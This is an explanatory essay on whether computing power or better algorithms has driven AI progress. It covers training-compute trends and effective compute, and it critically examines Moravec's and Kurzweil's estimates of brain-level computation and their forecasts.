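# Computing power or better algorithms: what has driven AI progress, and has hardware matched the human brain?

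## What is being compared: computing power, algorithms and brains

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved a great deal since about 2010, and researchers disagree about why. Some credit computing power, because chips became faster and cheaper, companies bought far more of them, and methods that had existed for decades began to work. Others credit better methods. The disagreement dates from at least the 1970s. It matters for forecasting because the price of computation has fallen fairly steadily for decades, while new ideas are hard to predict. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, used this price trend to predict when machine intelligence would arrive. Each estimated how much computing the human brain does, then extended the trend to find the year when an affordable computer could do as much. Their answers fell in or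 near the 2020s.

There are roughly three positions on what drives AI progress. The hardware view is that machine intelligence arrives once there is enough cheap computing power, and the methods follow without much trouble. The ideas view is that extra computing power achieves little until somebody discovers the right method. The third view is that nobody can separate the two, because many good ideas work well only on large machines.

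Recent models provide evidence for both explanations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that collects data on AI models and chips, describes the story of progress as "dominated by scale". But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms its GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation. GPT-5 can also spend extra computation on each answer, which complicates the comparison. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had received, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had.

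### Operations, instructions and bits

"Compute" means the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 3.7 × 2.1. A person with a pocket calculator might do one every five seconds. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, is rated at about 67 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At that speed, it does in one second what would take the person with the calculator about ten million years.

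Moravec used an older measure, MIPS, or million instructions per second. The usual reference for 1 MIPS was the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from 1977. An instruction is any single step a processor can perform, such as fetching a number from memory, comparing two numbers, jumping to another part of the program, or adding. Many instructions involve no arithmetic. On an early microprocessor without circuits for decimal numbers, one decimal multiplication took dozens of instructions or more, whereas a single instruction on a modern AI chip can trigger thousands of multiplications. There is therefore no fixed rate for converting MIPS to FLOP/s, and anyone who compares Moravec's figures with a current chip's rating has to assume one.

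Even FLOP/s is an imperfect measure, because a chip's rating depends on how precisely it stores each number. Computers store numbers in bits, or binary digits. Thirty-two bits hold a decimal number to about seven significant digits, sixteen to about three, and eight to little more than one. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, and neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common AI formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room for further gains of this kind.

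The H100's 8-bit rating is about 1,980 trillion operations per second, thirty times its ordinary 32-bit rating. Only about a factor of four comes from using shorter numbers. Most of the rest comes from "tensor cores", circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI elsewhere puts the ratio at 59, probably because it counts a mode in which the chip skips zeros. These ratings are all correct, but the choice between them can change a comparison between a chip and a brain by more than a factor of ten.

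Price-performance is how much computing speed a fixed sum of money buys, usually measured in FLOP/s per dollar. At its release price of about 34,000 dollars, the H100 provided roughly 2 billion 32-bit FLOP/s or 58 billion 8-bit operations per second for each dollar. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's 2016 P100 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Lower precision contributes to gains of this kind. Since the early 2010s, price-performance across chip generations has doubled about every two and a half years.

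All of these ratings measure only arithmetic, and a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index that also includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What a training run does

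Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. To predict the next word of a text, the computer turns the words so far into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of the first layer, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. The training program then works backwards through the layers to calculate whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have made the word that actually came next more probable, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. Bengio and colleagues say the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

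The cost follows from the procedure. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP, and the backward calculation costs about twice as much again. A standard approximation for training compute, the total computation spent once to produce a model, is therefore

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

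GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.1 × 10²³.

Using more compute means training a model with more weights, on more text, or both. A better algorithm changes the procedure so that the same number of operations produces a better model. For example, the transformer, the network design behind most current systems, has a mechanism called attention that lets the network rely more on the earlier words that are most relevant to the next one. Cleaner training text has a similar effect, and most measurements of "algorithmic" progress include it, although strictly it is an improvement in data.

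Running compute, also called inference compute, is what a finished model uses while it works. The model no longer has to correct its weights, so it takes about two FLOP per weight per token. A 300-word answer from GPT-3 took roughly 140 trillion FLOP, or about two seconds on an H100 at its rated 32-bit speed. Running compute has since become a way to improve results. So-called reasoning systems generate long intermediate working before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from this extra computation and from refinements after the main training stage.

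The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for five well-known models. The last column shows how long a single H100 would need if it ran constantly at its full rated 32-bit speed, which no real chip does.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2 hours |
| The original transformer (translation) | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 31 hours |
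| GPT-3 (language) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 150 years |
| GPT-4 (language and images) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 10,000 years |
| Grok 4 (language and images) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | about 240,000 years |

Developers reach such totals by running many chips in parallel. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single data centre could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month.

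### Putting methods and machines on one scale

To compare a better method with a bigger computer, researchers convert the method into compute. Suppose somebody finds a way to reach the same test score with a third of the training compute. A laboratory that can afford 10²⁵ FLOP now gets a model that would have cost 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the old method. The compute-equivalent gain is 3, and the laboratory's effective compute has tripled although it bought no new chips. Anson Ho, writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI in February 2026, gives the general definition:

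effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute.

Algorithmic progress here means the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, so a fivefold rise in training compute and a threefold gain from methods make it fifteen times larger. A natural way to split the credit is by logarithms, which in this example gives training compute log 5 / log 15, or about 59%, and methods the rest.

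The arithmetic assumes that a method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, an assumption Ho himself calls oversimplified. Some methods may save little in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. If a laboratory adopts such a method and then buys more chips, the purchase increases the gain from the method, and the 59% no longer means much. An algorithmic gain that grows with the compute used is called scale-dependent. The view that hardware and ideas cannot be separated depends largely on how common such gains are.

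### Four things "brain-level compute" can mean

Brain-level compute is hardware whose speed matches a stated estimate of the brain's processing rate. People have used phrases like this for four different claims, which are easy to confuse.

The easiest to satisfy is that the fastest supercomputer in the world matches the brain's rate. Price does not come into it.

Matching the same rate with a machine that costs 1,000 dollars, about the price of a personal computer, is much harder. A supercomputer that costs 100 million dollars is 100,000 times as expensive, and if price-performance doubles every two and a half years, closing that gap takes about 41 years. Two forecasters could agree exactly about the brain and the trend in chips and still name dates four decades apart, because one meant a supercomputer and the other a personal computer. The choice of number format can also shift the date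 by about twelve years on the same trend, because the H100's ratings vary thirtyfold between formats.

The claim that a training run matches a human lifetime of brain activity compares total computation, in FLOP, whereas the supercomputer and desktop comparisons use rates, in FLOP/s. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so the brain's total in FLOP by that age is about a billion times its assumed rate in FLOP/s. A developer can reach that total in a few months with hardware much faster than a brain, or over a longer time with slower hardware.

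Finally, a machine may have human ability, meaning that it can do what people can do. No number of FLOP/s guarantees this, because ability also depends on the software. A computer that matches the brain's rate but runs only a weather simulation can only predict the weather. On the hardware view, ability follows soon after the computing power becomes cheap, but that is a prediction about programmers and their methods, and it needs separate evidence.

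### The size of the change to be explained

The training compute of leading models rose about a billionfold in the just under thirteen years from AlexNet to Grok 4, or 5.1 times a year. Both models are hand-picked, but broader samples give similar rates. For 428 notable models published since 2010, Epoch AI reports growth of 4.4 times a year in its summary and 4.7 times (90% confidence interval 4.3 to 5.2) in the regression behind it. It attributes most of the growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better chips.

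Epoch AI defines frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute at their release. An earlier analysis found that the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. It also found that growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year, though the exact figures depend on whether one includes two versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that used unusually large amounts of compute. The latest figure on Epoch AI's dashboard, for frontier language models since 2020, is five times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold.

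Bengio and colleagues also estimate that training compute is growing about fivefold a year, and put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Their chart of training compute uses Epoch AI's data, so this is not really an independent check. In one place they write that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that a continued trend would mean roughly 3,000-fold growth. The gap between these figures shows how quickly such a rate compounds, since three years of fivefold growth multiply compute by 125 and five years multiply it by 3,125.

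Companies rarely publish their training compute, so many of the recent figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI labels its value for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An error of that size would barely affect a billionfold trend, but it matters a good deal when comparing models from one year to the next. In February 2026, Ho's impression was that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was probably the reason.

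## Moravec's case: machine intelligence arrives when the hardware does

Moravec came to the hardware view by trying to make a robot see. At Stanford University in the 1970s, he wrote programs that steered a vehicle by television camera. They took several minutes to process each frame, even though he had designed them to compute as little as possible. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec argued that computers were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at the things people do naturally, such as seeing and hearing. He compared AI to early aviation, writing that "with enough power anything will fly." Designing a good wing, he argued, is very hard when no engine can lift it, and much easier once some crude aeroplanes are in the air.

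The best-known version of the argument came twenty years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). Moravec held that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster computers, and he tried to calculate how fast the computers would have to become.

### From a retina to a whole brain

The calculation starts with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood its circuits fairly well, and robot vision programs already did some of the same work, so it offered an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina into the brain. Each carries signals about one small patch of the image, indicating an edge (a boundary between light and dark) or a movement. The retina does this about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions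 to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina does, the whole brain's computing power is equivalent to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

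This estimate is for software that does the brain's job by whatever means are efficient. It works out to about 1,000 instructions a second for each of 100 billion neurons, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind programs that reproduce what a thousand neurons achieve together. The estimate also covers only the computing needed to run the software. He expected the learning to happen at the factory, on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, with the results then copied into every robot.

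The estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina is the more reliable half of the calculation, because it is based on programs that roboticists had run. One reader complained that Moravec treated neurons as simple switches and ignored their internal workings. Moravec replied that he had compared the whole retina with a program that gets the same results, so the comparison already accounted for those workings, unless the retina does something nobody yet suspects.

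Multiplying by 100,000 is much less reliable. The same paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neurons therefore gives 1 million MIPS, or 10¹² instructions a second, a hundredth of Moravec's answer. Anders Sandberg, who studied computational neuroscience, pointed out the mismatch in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He concluded that the estimate might be too small, but a smaller ratio means it is too large.

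Even by volume, the brain-to-retina ratio of 100,000 is hard to reproduce. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres and is roughly a quarter of a millimetre thick. In his 1999 *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots*, he revised the width to two centimetres and counted only the tenth of a millimetre of thickness that contains image-processing circuitry. He put the weight of that layer at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier. Leaving out the light-sensing cells seems fair, but two centimetres is still too small. A larger retina lowers the estimate of the brain's computing power, because the same 1,000 MIPS is spread over more tissue.

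| Basis for scaling up from the retina | Brain as a multiple of the retina | Implied figure for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio stated in the 1998 paper | 100,000 | 100 million MIPS |
| Weight of the circuitry, as stated in 1999 | 75,000 | 75 million MIPS |
| Dimensions stated in 1998, taking a full square centimetre | 30,000 | 30 million MIPS |
| Real area, counting 0.1 mm of circuitry | about 14,000 | 14 million MIPS |
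| Real area and full thickness | about 5,500 | 5.5 million MIPS |
| Neuron counts stated in 1998 | 1,000 | 1 million MIPS |

With better anatomy, then, Moravec's preferred method gives something like a tenth of his published figure.

Moravec's argument for using volume is reasonable. Evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same material and energy. He therefore expected brains to get as much computation as possible out of each cubic centimetre, however many cells that took. Neurons in the brain are also much larger than those in the retina, and one with ten thousand synapses (connections between neurons) might do as much computation as fifty small ones.

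The argument still depends on the retina being typical of the brain, and Moravec agreed that it might not be. Evolution may have packed the retina unusually densely because vision matters so much and the retina has to be thin, which would make his figure for the brain too high. But unlike the retina, the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs there and would make the figure too low. Sandberg leaned towards the figure being too low, since the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His own rough count of signals in the cortex was a hundred times higher than Moravec's figure.

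Even a hundredfold error in either direction would shift Moravec's forecast by less than seven years if computer performance doubled every year, as he believed it was doing in the late 1990s. At the slower pace of recent AI chips, the shift would be about seventeen years.

### Memory and chess as cross-checks

One of Moravec's two other reasons to believe the figure concerns memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each of its 100 million MIPS. Moravec pointed out that computers have kept to roughly that ratio throughout their history. A machine with much less memory can run only small programs, and one with much more is unpleasantly slow, so customers buy something in between.

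The match is neat, but it may not mean much. The figure of one byte per synapse is a guess ("lets say one byte's worth"), although Sandberg thought experience with models of neurons supported it. The ratio reflects what suits people who sit in front of computers, and there is no obvious reason why it should hold for a brain. Moravec himself listed machines that don't fit it, such as time-lapse security cameras.

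The other cross-check is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Deep Blue had 256 special-purpose chips and examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, though only at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took Kasparov's close match with Deep Blue as support for the retina calculation.

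But nobody had measured what share of Kasparov's brain goes into chess. A tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible, so almost any result would have passed the check. The check also measures the computing power needed for Deep Blue's method of searching enormous numbers of positions, which Kasparov didn't use. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on an ordinary personal computer at about 8 million positions a second. By Moravec's reasoning, the share of a brain needed for championship chess had fallen from a thirtieth to less than a seven-hundredth in nine years.

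### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet AI achieved little. Moravec, who argues that hardware sets the pace, explains that AI researchers never got the benefit. Each year a dollar bought more computing, but researchers had fewer dollars to spend on each machine. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his book *Robot*, AI laboratories had access to 10-million-dollar computers in the mid-1960s, when the United States was increasing defence funding in response to Sputnik. They were using million-dollar computers by the 1970s, 100,000-dollar minicomputers by the early 1980s, and 10,000-dollar workstations by the late 1980s. All of these machines ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec rated as barely the brainpower of an insect.

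By 1990, 1 MIPS cost only 1,000 dollars and there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, so the machines began to get faster. They reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years, programs started to read printed text and take dictation. In 1995 the experimental vehicle Navlab V crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95% of the way. In 1996 a theorem-proving program ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

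Moravec also gave an account of how faster machines lead to better methods, which is probably the strongest part of his case. At 1 MIPS, a programmer has to craft every step by hand because there is no computing power to spare. At 100 MIPS, a program can weigh its input against many hypotheses, which takes so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure can tune them better than a person can. Programs for reading text followed this course. In the late 1980s, they ran on 10-MIPS machines and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Trainable programs appeared once machines passed 100 MIPS, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from examples. On this account, researchers could have thought of learning much earlier, and some did, but their machines would have been too slow for it to be useful.

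Chess is a useful comparison because its programs were not limited to 1 MIPS. Computer companies liked the publicity and lent their best machines. The programs improved steadily, from a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1956 to above 2,700 in 1997. Moravec gave some credit to "a handful of good ideas", but much more to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that the machines could explore. For example, in March 1977, in the middle of the freeze, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against class A and expert players. It ran on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used.

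### McCarthy's view that theory was missing

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought that existing computers were roughly good enough and that the field lacked theory. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy used to joke about needing two Newtons and three Einsteins.

In May 1976, within weeks of reading *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), McCarthy set out his objections in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of the time, "well enough programmed", could reach it, and perhaps human-level vision too. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the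 millionfold increase Moravec wanted, so the two disagreed less than it first appears.

McCarthy's best argument was that slow hardware does not prevent a demonstration. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and merely took too long to run. McCarthy called this "simply false" and replied that if such a solution existed, Moravec could run it once, slowly, and show everybody. By Moravec's own estimates, a laboratory computer could fully process a million-point picture in 160,000 seconds, just under two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

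The 1978 version of the essay still included the sentence about known solutions without demonstrating it, but it did offer something like an answer, which is that finding a program that works takes many attempts. Moravec's vision program needed several minutes a frame, and he often had to process tens of frames before he could tell whether a change had helped. Many of his better ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so that one trial would take days or weeks. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he granted that the idea that existing hardware was sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning" but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

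Judging by AlexNet, the image-recognition network from 2012, McCarthy was probably right that his generation's computers could have run a respectable vision program, very slowly. AlexNet performs about 1.5 billion operations to classify one picture, which would take less than half an hour at a million operations a second, although no AI laboratory's computer in 1976 could have held the network in memory. But training AlexNet at that speed would have taken about 15,000 years, so nobody could have used those computers to create it.

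### Did the freeze cause the slow progress?

AI progressed slowly for the thirty years that its hardware was slow, and both sped up at about the same time, which fits Moravec's account but does not prove it. The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec which computer mattered. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, Hanson argued, one could speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest machine that anyone in AI can use, Moravec's chart of typical machines is irrelevant, since some laboratories had powerful parallel computers before 1990.

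Moravec had a good answer about the parallel computers, which was that their power was hard to use. He spent a sabbatical in 1992 trying to run his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from the ordinary workstation on his desk.

Moravec conceded more in his answer about firing researchers. He worked through a toy model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach full AI in year 20, when the price of computing has fallen a millionfold. If the same budget is spent on only ten researchers, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time, since discoveries depend partly on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". By this reasoning, AI progress needs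 human trial and error as well as computing power. He still held that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

Hanson also suspected a selection effect. The examples that tracked hardware were chess, vision, speech and handwriting, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they looked limited by computing power. Those researchers worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and there is no particular reason to expect faster chips to help with those. Moravec answered that intelligence needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second, but he did not show that the knowledge would come at the same pace as the chips. In speech recognition, for example, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II system had more processing power than its predecessors, but it also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings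 by thousands of volunteers, and we can't tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

Chess is a weaker control than it looks, for a similar reason. Its rules are exact, so a program can turn extra speed directly into deeper search. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, made this point in the same exchange and added that Go was already much harder to attack this way. He also reminded Moravec that the Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and that "not much came out of it". Causation can also run from progress to hardware, as when sponsors lent machines to chess because its progress was visible and prestigious.

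Some areas of AI also advanced on 1 MIPS computers. Moravec's 1978 survey mentions Mathlab, an MIT program that handled symbolic algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those fields. The evidence fits the narrower claim that the hardware of 1960 to 1990 was too slow for researchers to find working methods for vision and speech. That claim leaves open whether fast enough hardware alone would have been sufficient, and it has little bearing on common sense or reasoning.

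### What Moravec forecast, and for when

Moravec made many forecasts over thirty years, and people often mix them up. He usually gave separate dates for brain-level hardware and for human-level ability.

| Year of forecast | Brain-level hardware | Human-level ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | In about ten years, for a million dollars | "Perhaps by the next decade" |
| 1988 | In a 10-million-dollar supercomputer before 2010; in a 1,000-dollar computer by 2030 | Robots that work alongside people in half a century |
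| 1998 | In home computers before 2030 | In every field within half a century |
| 1999 | In personal computers in 30 or 40 years | By 2040 |
| 2008 | In personal computers in 20 or 30 years | By 2040 |

The 1978 forecast was wrong, and the rest of it could not be tested because the hardware it required did not arrive in time. It required about 10¹² operations a second by the late 1980s. In *The Universal Robot*, from 1991, Moravec still described the Cray 2, which did about a thousandth of that, as a world-leading supercomputer. He defends the forecast by saying that he had assumed a crash programme. He says he first imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, then something like the weapons laboratories, and by the mid-1980s had stopped expecting either.

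Moravec made a more careful estimate in *Mind Children* (1988), where he first used the retina calculation. He scaled it up by neuron count, with a ratio of 10,000, and arrived at 10¹³ operations a second. In *Robot* (1999), he scaled by volume instead, which raised the requirement tenfold to 10¹⁴. His date for cheap machines stayed at about 2030 because newer data suggested that prices were falling faster than he had thought.

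The date depends heavily on Moravec's choice of 1,000 dollars as the price that matters. He expected the largest supercomputers to exceed the brain's power by about 2008, but doubted that anyone would use one for AI. He saw no reason to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, found this hard to follow. A 1,000-dollar artificial brain that worked ordinary hours for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour. Grace (2015) argued that somebody would build one as soon as it cost about a million dollars, which on her reading of the price trend brings the date forward by a bit more than a decade.

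*Robot* and the 1999 article also laid out a schedule of abilities. Robots with lizard-like minds, at 5,000 MIPS, would do simple chores by 2010. Later generations would reach the level of a mouse at 100,000 MIPS and a monkey at 5 million, and robots with human intelligence would follow by 2040. Moravec said it would count against him if specific human or animal skills still eluded robots after computers had enough power to match the whole brain. His animal comparisons were loose, however. He equated a guppy with 1,000 MIPS in 1999 and 10,000 in 2008, and he raised the figure for a lizard from 5,000 MIPS to 20,000. *Robots*, an outline from 2000, had already postponed the lizard-like machines to 2020.

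Moravec still expected human-level robots by 2040 when his 1999 article was updated for *Scientific American*'s *Rise of the Robots* (2008). The original allowed 30 or 40 years for closing the gap between personal computers and the brain, and the update allowed 20 or 30. Some readers nevertheless think he postponed human-level machines as well. Grace quotes the updated figure from a 2009 web posting of the article and takes it as a longer forecast than his earlier ones. If his hardware date slipped at all, it slipped earlier, from "before 2030" in the paper to somewhere between 2029 and 2039, the range implied by the 1999 article.

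In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that the ten trillion operations a second needed for a humanlike computer "would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010". AGIRecord, an anonymous website that tracks failed AI predictions, cites the book as predicting human-level AI for 2010, but the book's forecast for that date was about hardware. That forecast came true early. In 2004, by Moravec's account, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. The essay *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) calls the book's other hardware forecast, for 1,000-dollar machines, "remarkably accurate".

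Apart from his failed forecast of the 1970s, Moravec's dates for machines reaching human ability were all later than 2010. *Mind Children* has a section headed "Human Equivalence in 40 Years", which would mean 2028, although the text under it is about the power of personal computers. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. The earliest of these dates is from April 1998, when he told a commenter he was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

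## Kurzweil's case: the price of computation falls at an accelerating rate

Moravec based his dates on how fast computing was getting cheaper in his own time, but Kurzweil thought the fall in price was itself speeding up. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each stage of a technology provides the tools for building the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design better ones. He also held that success attracts more money, which raises the growth rate itself.

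Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 "famous" calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. For each one, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. According to Kurzweil, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

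### Growth whose rate also grows

In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period, while in double exponential growth that factor also rises. In the example below, both quantities grow tenfold in the first decade, doubling about every three years. The first continues at that pace, while the second's doubling time halves every decade.

| Years elapsed | Steady exponential | Double exponential |
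|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 40 | 10,000 | 1,000 trillion |

Kurzweil fitted a gentler curve of the second kind to his machines:

calculations per second for 1,000 dollars = 10ᴱ, where E = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.

For 1900, E is −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, E is 9.4, so the same amount bought about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The doubling time on this curve falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

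The acceleration makes little difference to the date when 1,000 dollars buys a brain's worth of computing. Kurzweil's curve reaches 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his 2005 figure for one brain, around 2023. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value, the date would be about 2026. The acceleration matters much more for later dates. Kurzweil predicted that 1,000 dollars would buy the power of all human brains combined by around 2049, but with the doubling time fixed at its 2000 value, that would happen in about 2066.

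He also tried to derive the curve, in an appendix to his 2005 book titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, like money at compound interest, which gives an ordinary exponential. To get the second level of growth, he adds total spending on computing, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially as well:

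dW/dt = c × N × W, with N = e^(kt), so W is proportional to exp((c/k) × e^(kt)).

The acceleration in this model comes entirely from exponential growth in spending. The model also assumes that each addition to knowledge improves computers as much as the last one did. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative because, he argues, separate innovations multiply one another's effects. The assumption would be optimistic if engineers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

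### What one brain costs, book by book

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) estimates the human brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a personal computer to reach that speed by around 2020.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil separated two purposes. One is functional equivalence, which needs only efficient software that gets the same results, as in Moravec's estimate. He collected three estimates for this:

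- Moravec's retina calculation, which gives about 10¹⁴.
- Software by the engineer Lloyd Watts that locates sounds as well as people do. It needs about 10¹¹ calculations a second, and the corresponding regions contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴.
- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed about 10⁸ calculations a second and scales up to 10¹⁵.

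Kurzweil took the agreement between the three estimates as a sign that they were about right, then used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. But all three extrapolate from a small region of the brain to the whole, so they could share the same error.

The other purpose is to simulate a particular person's brain, with its memories and personality. Kurzweil estimated that the brain's connections carry about 10¹⁶ signals a second, and he allowed 1,000 calculations for each to capture the complicated behaviour of real neurons. That gives 10¹⁹ calculations a second, a thousand times the functional figure.

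Kurzweil's headline estimate therefore only halved between 1999 and 2005, but he changed how he calculated it. In 1999 he counted the events at the connections and allowed one calculation for each. By 2005 he was estimating how much computation efficient software would need and rounding up, and he used the count of connections for the much larger simulation figure.

| Work | Calculations per second for one brain | When 1,000 dollars buys that |
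|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Around 2020 |
| Kurzweil's essay (2001) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Around 2023 in its list of dates, around 2020 in its text |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), main text | 10¹⁶ | 2025 from the chart, around 2020 with shortcuts |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10¹⁶ | Around 2023 |

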